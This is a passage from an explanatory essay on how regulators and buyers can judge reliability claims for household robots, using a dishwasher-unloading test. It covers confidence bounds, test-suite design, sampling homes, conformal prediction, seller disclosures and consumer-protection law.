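> Version 4.1 broke something in 20 of 1,000 unloadings across 20 homes, which were chosen as the annex describes. For other homes chosen in the same way, the average breakage rate is probably between 0.3% and 4.4%. Nobody was injured, but even if one unloading in 1,000 caused an injury, a test of this size would have no injuries more than a third of the time.

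A regulator can rely on this statement as a record of the test. Its last sentence keeps readers from taking the absence of injuries as proof of safety.

**"No failures found in 10,000 adversarial scenes."** A maker can write this truthfully after a very poor search, and if the search was guided, the rule of three cannot convert the result into a failure rate. A regulator needs to know how well the search finds faults. An independent laboratory could test this by planting 20 different faults in copies of the software and running the search on each. If the search found all 20, the laboratory could be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of faults of that kind. If the search found 15, the figure would drop to about 54%.

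> An independent laboratory searched 10,000 simulated scenes, within limits set by the regulator, and found none in which version 4.1 cut, burned or struck a person. The same search found all 20 faults that the laboratory had planted in copies of the software.

The corrected statement is about harm, and the laboratory can repeat the search after every update. However, the statement still doesn't include a failure rate, and real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

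**"At most 7% under any shift of 0.05 in total variation."** The 7% leaves out sampling error. With the upper confidence limit of 2.9%, the bound is 7.9%. Few officials will know what a shift of 0.05 in total variation is, but a slightly stronger assumption is easy to put into words:

> If at least 19 in 20 unloadings in customers' homes come from the same mix of situations as our test, we are 95% confident that version 4.1 breaks something in at most 7.8% of all unloadings. This limit holds even if it breaks something in every unloading outside that mix.

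The bound is 95% × 2.9% + 5%, or about 7.8%. The added 5% remains even if the robot injures no one in the test, so this kind of bound cannot show that serious injuries are rare.

**"About one home in eight exceeds 5%."** This estimate comes from the Beta curve, and it falls to one in twenty if the worst home is left out. Any statement made without a curve must be much weaker. The worst home's rate is clearly above 5%, even after allowing for the tester having picked it out for its bad result. The rate in the home with five breakages could be below 5%. A home with no breakages could still have a rate above 5%, because 50 clean unloadings give an upper limit of 5.8%.

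> One of the 20 homes had a breakage rate clearly above 5%. In each of the other 19, 50 unloadings were too few to tell whether the rate was above or below 5%.

This result is disappointing after 1,000 unloadings, but a regulator can use it to design the next test. Showing with 95% confidence that one home's breakage rate is below 5% requires 59 unloadings in that home without a breakage.

**"The 5% limit holds up to this radius."** This is the easiest of the five statements to check, because anyone with the counts can recalculate the radius. But the radius is also easy to inflate by leaving out a difficult home. Dropping the worst one would raise the density-ratio factor from 2.5 to 4.75, before any allowance for sampling error.

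> Version 4.1 broke something in 20 of 1,000 unloadings when tested in homes that the regulator chose. We are 95% confident that its breakage rate stays below 5% if no recorded combination of dishes, wetness, position and lighting is more than 1.7 times as common in use as in the test.

A regulator could compare the 1.7 with logs from customers' homes and act if wet wine glasses were three times as common there as in the test homes. There might be no radius to report for serious injuries, because 1,000 unloadings are too few to show that the robot meets a strict limit even in the test homes.

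Better wording fixes many of these faults, but someone other than the maker has to choose the scenes, because the maker could choose easy ones.

### Fixed test suites

The simplest way to take the choice away from makers is to test every robot in the same scenes. China has gone furthest in this direction. Since June 2026 it has had a standard method for testing robots in simulation and reality, which covers the test environments, task library, procedure and scoring. In *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (郭, 2026), Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology defends the standard, arguing that a common measure helps customers choose products and keeps bad ones from driving out good ones. A fixed suite also suits frequent software updates. If the old and new versions face identical scenes, and the laboratory repeats each scene enough times to average out luck, any difference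 in results comes from the software.

The main objection is that makers will prepare for the test. Engineers fix the failures they can see, and with a published suite they see the same few hundred scenes every month. The score can then rise without much improvement in homes, even if nobody cheats. Existing benchmarks show that a good score may not carry over to other scenes. OpenVLA-OFT did much worse when conditions changed during an episode, and Gemma 4 31B did worse in ten new simulated homes than in the original house, though neither result shows that anyone had trained for the test.

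The average score also depends on the suite's mix of scenes, which acts as a hidden base distribution.

A regulator can keep most of the advantages by publishing the rules that generate scenes but not the scenes themselves. The laboratory draws the scenes at random only after the maker has submitted a finished version, much as the program in the KALLAX benchmark draws a new shelf layout. Makers may practise on as many generated scenes as they like, because a robot that can handle the whole range has learned what the regulator wanted. However, one maker may get harder scenes than another, so the laboratory needs to use either many scenes or the same scenes for all robots tested in the same period.

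### Whether the regulator should choose the homes

The European Union leaves conformity assessment to the manufacturer, on the grounds that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best. This is a good reason to let manufacturers assess hazards such as hot motors and pinched fingers, but a weak one for letting them choose the test homes, because a robot maker has no special knowledge of customers' homes and has an interest in choosing easy ones.

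A regulator could instead draw addresses at random, pay the households to take part, and use the same homes for every maker. Suppose at most one home in ten may have a breakage rate above 5%. The laboratory draws 30 homes and runs 155 unloadings in each. The robot passes if it breaks something at most three times in each home.

A home with a rate above 5% has at most a 4.6% chance of producing three breakages or fewer. If more than a tenth of homes have such a rate, the chance that a randomly drawn home passes is less than

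0.9 + 0.1 × 0.046 = 0.9046,

and the chance that all 30 pass is less than 0.9046^30, or about 4.9%. A robot that breaks the rule will therefore rarely get through. A robot with a rate of 0.2% in every home would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% about 78% of the time. The second robot easily meets the rule, so its maker could fairly complain about the 22% chance of failing. Allowing more breakages would reduce that chance but would require more unloadings.

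This plan needs no Beta curve and no radius, but it takes 4,650 unloadings. At one a day in each home, the test would last about five months, and a maker that updates its software often would have replaced the tested version long before the end. A regulator could reasonably require the full test for major versions and a quick run in generated scenes for minor updates. Cost also matters because about 98% of companies in the European machinery sector are small or medium-sized. A shared panel of homes would spread recruiting costs, but refusals to take part would still bias the sample.

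Even a good sample describes only one country at one time, so a regulator would need a radius for other markets and later years. There is a strong argument for setting the same radius for every maker, because it is a claim about how much homes differ, and that does not depend on whose robot is in them. Critics can reply that officials know no more about this than makers do, and that an official figure may look better founded than it is. But a regulator can revise the radius using logs from every maker's launches, while each maker sees only its own customers.

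### What driverless cars have that household robots lack

Regulators of driverless cars can already use a kind of evidence that doesn't exist for household robots. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The miles came from actual use, so Waymo didn't have to assume a distribution of roads. Regulators can also judge the result against human drivers, and it concerns injuries. However, Waymo did the analysis itself, and the figure covers only the places where its cars have driven. A new city would have a different mix of roads and weather.

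A robot maker could count dishwasher unloadings as easily as Waymo counts miles, but there is no human injury rate per unloading to compare against. When the European Commission decides which kinds of machinery need stricter checks, it has to consider accident data from sources such as the European Injury Database, as well as known "close calls". Injury records can show how many people cut themselves on glass, but not how many dishwashers people unloaded without getting hurt.

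A survey could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Suppose it found that people cut themselves once in 20,000 unloadings. By the rule of three, 60,000 robot unloadings without a cut would show with 95% confidence that the robot's rate was lower in the homes where it worked. A fleet of 1,000 robots could do that many in two months. The survey would have to cover similar homes, because households that buy an early robot may have more wine glasses or fewer small children than most.

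Such data may still be years away. Erikk Cass of iMerit says humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems for collecting and learning from failures (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). Cass has an interest in saying so, since iMerit sells data services, but no maker of household robots has published anything comparable to Waymo's analysis.

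A regulator may also need to act on specific failures when the overall rate is good. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. California acted on a few specific failures, without an estimate of how often cars meet such closures, and let the cars keep running on city streets. A regulator of household robots could likewise restrict a single task, for example by barring a robot from carrying hot pans but still letting it fold towels.

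## Which statements a buyer can rely on

A regulator can judge the dishwasher robot by how the whole fleet performs, because good and bad homes both count towards the total. A buyer has one kitchen, almost certainly not among the 20 tested, and wants to know how often the robot will break things there. An average that is exactly right for the fleet can be far off for that kitchen. But the buyer knows what is in the cupboards and can watch the robot work there for a few weeks.

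### One kitchen, many groups

Suppose the tester also noted a few features of each test home, with these invented results:

| Homes in the test | Breakages | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 20 in 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 8 flats | 2 in 400 | 0.5% |
| 5 homes with a dog | 11 in 250 | 4.4% |
| 6 homes with heavy crockery | 5 in 300 | 1.7% |
| 2 flats with a dog | 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
| Flats with a dog and heavy crockery | None tested | Unknown |

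A buyer who lives in a flat with a dog and heavy crockery belongs to all of these groups. Each rate is correct for its group, but the rates differ by a factor of almost nine, and nothing in them shows which one to apply to this buyer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Here, narrower groups contain fewer homes, so their rates are less reliable, and the group that fits this buyer best contains no homes.

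Some of the differences may also be due to luck. Ten of the 11 breakages in homes with dogs happened in the worst home. Even if dogs made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the worst home was one of the five with a dog.

A hierarchical model can include several features at once, so that data from houses with dogs help estimate the failure rate in flats with dogs. This assumes that a dog affects the failure rate about as much in a flat as in a house, and data from 20 homes are enough to estimate the effects of only one or two such features. Knowing why the robot fails helps more. If it drops wet wine glasses, the buyer can check whether they own any and can probably ignore whether they have a dog. The narrowest useful class is the buyer's own home, but there are no data for it until the robot arrives.

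### A year of unloadings

A buyer who runs the dishwasher daily has 365 unloadings a year. If every home had a breakage rate of 2%, the chance of a year without a breakage would be 0.98^365, or about 0.06%, so almost every buyer would see at least one. That chance is very different under the Beta curve fitted to the test and under the two-cluster population, in which 90% of homes have a rate of 0.56% and 10% have a rate of 15%, although both also average 2%.

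| Assumed population | Average breakages per home in a year | Homes with at least one in a year | Homes with none in 50 unloadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every home at 2% | 7.3 | 99.9% | 36% |
| Beta curve | 7.3 | 49% | 71% |
| Two clusters | 7.3 | 88% | 68% |

Under the Beta curve, about half of all homes have no breakages, the other half average 15 each, and roughly one home in ten has more than 20.

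The test results don't fit a single rate, but they don't distinguish between the other two populations, in which 49% and 88% of homes have a breakage within a year. That share depends on how many homes have rates of a few tenths of a percent, which are hard to tell from zero after only 50 unloadings per home. Even if exactly 70% of all homes would get through 50 unloadings without a breakage, as 14 of the 20 test homes did, the share with a breakage within a year could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. It is lowest if the homes that break nothing in 50 unloadings never break anything, and highest if every home has the same rate of about 0.7%.

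A buyer therefore shouldn't rely on "about half of homes will have no breakages this year". The average of about seven breakages a year is safer, and is the right figure for budgeting if the buyer knows nothing that sets the home apart. At $5 a glass, that is about $37 a year, but few homes will have a year close to the average. The most dependable statement about a single home doesn't extrapolate beyond the test. It is that about three homes in ten will break something in the first 50 unloadings, with an exact 95% interval of 12% to 54%, if the buyer's home is exchangeable with the tested ones.

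### What the first seven weeks add

Once the robot is at work, the buyer can apply the shrinkage formula to the home's own record. With the Beta curve, it becomes

estimate = (0.175 + breakages so far) / (8.8 + unloadings so far).

Before the first unloading, this model gives a 2% chance of a breakage per unloading. After 50 unloadings without a breakage, it gives 0.175 / 58.8, or 0.3%, which means about one breakage in the next 365 unloadings. After ten breakages in 50, it gives about 17%, or 63 in the next 365. The two-cluster population gives 0.56% and 15% for the same two cases. The two models differ by a factor of almost two after 50 unloadings without a breakage, but under both, the robot is poorly suited to a home with ten breakages.

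The two distributions also give similar results for a right of return. Suppose every buyer returns the robot if it breaks three or more things in the first 50 unloadings. Under the Beta curve, about 13% of buyers return it, and the average breakage rate falls from 2% across all homes to 0.7% in the homes that keep it. With two clusters, 10% return it and the rate falls to 0.6%. Either way, buyers who keep the robot can expect two or three breakages a year instead of seven. The rule works because breakage rates differ so much between homes. If every home had the same rate, returns would depend only on luck.

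### Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction

Those updates depend on an assumed distribution of rates. Earlier distribution-free methods for a new home avoided that assumption, but the one from Lee and colleagues predicts only the first observation in that home, so it can't use the buyer's own record. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends that method to a home that already has a few observations.

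The new home's record is shorter than the others for a reason unrelated to how the test homes were run, so the new home can't simply be added as a 21st test home. The method handles this by assigning the new home a record length. Suppose the robot has done 20 unloadings in the buyer's kitchen, and the buyer wants a range for the robot's peak grip force in the next unloading.

1. Find the test homes with more than 20 unloadings. All 20 qualify, with 50 each.
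2. Pick one of them at random as a "donor". Treat the buyer's home as if it too would have 50 unloadings, and set the donor's data aside.
3. In each of the remaining 19 homes and the buyer's, average the force over the first ten unloadings to find what is typical there. (If some test homes had been too short to qualify, a general prediction trained on them would be blended in.)
4. Score each later unloading by how far its force was from that home's typical value. Each test home supplies 40 scores. The buyer's home supplies ten, and the 30 that have not happened yet count as infinite.
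5. Give each of the 20 homes the same total weight, and find the smallest score that has at least 95% of the weight at or below it. The range is the buyer's typical force plus or minus that score.

Each score has a weight of 1/800, so the limit is the 760th lowest of the 770 known scores. A 95% range needs at least 19 scores, so the buyer's ten alone could not have given one.

Early observations from the new group can make the ranges much narrower. In a simulation with 20 reference groups of 21 observations and a 90% target, the older method's ranges averaged 33.5 units wide. With 20 early observations from the new group, the new method's ranges averaged 13.6 units and contained the next value 89% of the time, which is within simulation error of the target. Mallick and colleagues also predicted the incomes of individual immigrants in Californian districts. Using 20 earlier respondents from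 the same district narrowed the average range from about $531,000 to $175,000, and coverage was still 94%.

The range contains the next observation with at least the stated probability. As with the earlier methods, this holds only on average over new homes, even though the range uses the buyer's own data. The range doesn't give an upper limit on the home's breakage rate. The method is also of little use if the data record only whether something broke, because predicting "nothing will break" is already right for 98% of unloadings.

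The guarantee assumes that the homes are exchangeable, that the unloadings within a home are independent draws from one distribution, and that the number of test unloadings in a home is unrelated to how hard the home is. The last assumption would be false if testers left early wherever the robot kept breaking things. The buyer must also fix the number of early observations in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who consults the method only after a bad week.

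### A new baby, a move and an update

Both the Beta update and the conformal range assume that future unloadings will resemble earlier ones. That assumption fails when a new baby arrives, because bottles and small plastic parts fill the rack, and 50 unloadings of plates without a failure provide little evidence about them. As a rough guess, the buyer could keep the 0.3% estimate for ordinary loads and go back to 2% for loads with bottles. If half the loads contain bottles, the overall estimate is 1.15%. Each breakage may also do more harm once the baby is crawling on the kitchen floor.

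A household that moves takes its glasses but leaves the dishwasher, the lighting and the floor. The old record is still useful if the glasses caused the breakages. If the dishwasher rack caused them, the buyer should start again from 2%, probably long after any right of return has expired.

Software updates are the hardest of the three, because they can make the results from the 20 test homes out of date along with the buyer's own record. They may also be frequent. Jungco (2026), in *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, reports that the Isaac 0, a laundry-folding robot from Weave Robotics, improves through weekly updates. A dishwasher robot updated weekly would do seven unloadings per version. Seven unloadings without a breakage lower the estimate only from 2% to 1.1% before the next version arrives. Most updates probably help on average, but they can still make the robot worse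 with one household's glasses. A buyer can reasonably carry over some confidence from the old version if the maker publishes results for both versions in the same scenes.

### How sellers describe reliability

Among the sellers considered here, the company Sunday gives the most detailed account of reliability. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that its laundry-folding robot, Memo, failed seven times in 785 attempts, a success rate of 99.1%. The company lists what it left out, such as socks and underwear, and states that it used no data from the test homes to adapt the robot. It breaks the results down by garment, starting position, side of the bed and colour of the sheets. Blouses did worst, with 18 successes in 19 attempts.

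Sunday doesn't report failures by home, which is the breakdown a buyer most needs, or the number of homes. Suppose there were 20 homes with about 39 attempts each. If all seven failures had happened in one home, the robot would have failed 18% of the time there and never in the others, but the published total would be the same. Sunday has already put its evaluation videos online, so adding a home number to each would take little work.

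Memo's product page is less careful. Sunday writes there, "Every home is different. Memo works in yours." A buyer learns more from a statement further down the page, where Sunday says that it is still improving the reliability of Memo's skills so that they work in customers' homes, and that it won't sell the robot until it has finished a trial with families.

As of June 2026, 1X's *NEO*, the sales page for the company's humanoid, gave many numbers for the hardware but no success rate for chores. For those, it offered "basic autonomy" that grows over time. According to the page, the tendons that move the robot's joints should last two million load cycles, and the hands can survive under water. The page also gave a safety figure, a score below 250 on a head injury scale. This could be useful in any home because it concerns how hard the robot can hit someone, but a buyer would need to know what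 kind of impact 1X measured to interpret it.

Remote help makes all such figures harder to interpret, because a success rate achieved with it measures the robot and its helpers together. Jungco reports that Weave's staff step in to correct the Isaac 0's mistakes. A developer's blog post, Reece (2026), quotes the FAQ for the Isaac 0's successor, the Isaac 1, which promises autonomy "with teleoperation assistance when needed to guarantee we complete tasks". Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from elsewhere. A buyer who only wants folded shirts may not mind this help, but the success rate could fall if the company cut the number of helpers. Reece also argues that a robot that can't work autonomously and in private isn't ready for homes.

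### What the law requires of a claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's policy on evidence for advertising, FTC (1984), requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before making it. The evidence required depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false, and the cost of testing. The policy also covers claims that an advertisement only implies, if a reasonable reader would infer them. Evidence gathered afterwards doesn't undo the violation, so a robot maker can't advertise a breakage rate now and wait for customers' robots to confirm it.

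Safety claims must meet a higher standard, which the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* describes as competent and reliable scientific evidence from qualified people using methods their profession accepts. Overstating the strength of the evidence is also unlawful. A maker who printed the dishwasher robot's interval of 1.2% to 3.1% as a forecast for new homes might be at legal risk, because statisticians know that the interval doesn't account for differences between homes.

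The FTC's case against Workado involved something very like the reference class problem. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had tuned the underlying model only for academic writing, and that independent tests on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%. The settlement bars Workado from making claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence. A robot maker that tests in tidy show kitchens and advertises to families could face the same argument, but a gap between 2% and 3.2% would be much harder to prosecute than the 45-percentage-point gap alleged against Workado. The commission's latest proposal on AI accuracy does not change these rules. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal concerns developers who alter a model's outputs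 in response to state laws.

European law gives buyers several overlapping rights, but none of them sets a failure rate. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, authorities can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the trader has none. The Sale of Goods Directive of 2019 makes the seller liable for two years if a product doesn't perform as well as buyers can reasonably expect, taking advertising into account. A buyer could therefore hold the seller to a published rate, but would struggle to prove from four broken glasses that the true rate was above 2%.

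The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and drops the €500 threshold for property damage, so even a broken bowl can in principle support a claim. The owner must still show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one breakage in 50 unloadings may not be enough to show that.

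### What a seller could disclose or offer

The average is the easiest figure to print and to compare between robots. It also suits a buyer who cares only about the expected cost of broken glasses. But most homes will do better than the average and a few much worse, and buyers can't tell which kind they have.

A range across homes would show that, but buyers may misread it. In the dishwasher test, the interval of 0.3% to 4.4% describes the uncertainty about the average rate, but many buyers would take it as the span from the best home to the worst. The worst test home had a rate of 20%. Printing counts instead can avoid this problem: of 20 homes, 14 had no breakages in 50 unloadings, four had one or two, one had five and one had ten. Surveys could test whether buyers understand the counts better, and the FTC already accepts surveys as evidence of what consumers expect from a claim.

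Unlike either figure, a list of known failure conditions lets buyers use what they know about their own kitchens. The dishwasher robot broke 12 of 30 wet wine glasses in the laboratory. At that 40% rate, a buyer who puts two in the upper rack every week could expect about 42 broken glasses a year, though sampling error alone allows a range of 24 to 62. Such a buyer would do better to wash them by hand. Lists are never complete, however, and a long one soon reads like the warnings in a manual, which protect the maker more than the buyer. A short list with counts, ordered by severity, would be harder to ignore.

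The robust bound is less useful to a buyer. A buyer could check whether any recorded situation is more than five times as common at home as in the test. If none is, the limit of 14.5% still allows up to 53 breakages a year, which is too loose a limit to help most people decide.

Of these options, only a trial with a right of return tests the robot in the buyer's own kitchen. It also makes the maker bear the cost of homes where the robot works badly, which gives the maker a reason to fix the problems there or warn those buyers not to buy. A maker who knew that the robot would be useless in a third of homes could hardly afford to offer such a trial.

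Existing return rights come close but are too short or too expensive. EU law lets people who buy online withdraw within 14 days, but the seller can reduce the refund for use beyond what it takes to see how the product works, and 14 unloadings without a failure lower the estimated failure rate only to 0.8%. Customers who subscribe to 1X's Neo can return it after the six-month minimum term, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. Six months allows about 180 unloadings but costs $2,994.

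A trial of 50 unloadings with a full refund would identify most of the homes where the dishwasher robot fails often, provided the software and the amount of remote help stay the same afterwards. It would reveal almost nothing about the risk of scalds or fires, which are too rare to show up in so few unloadings.
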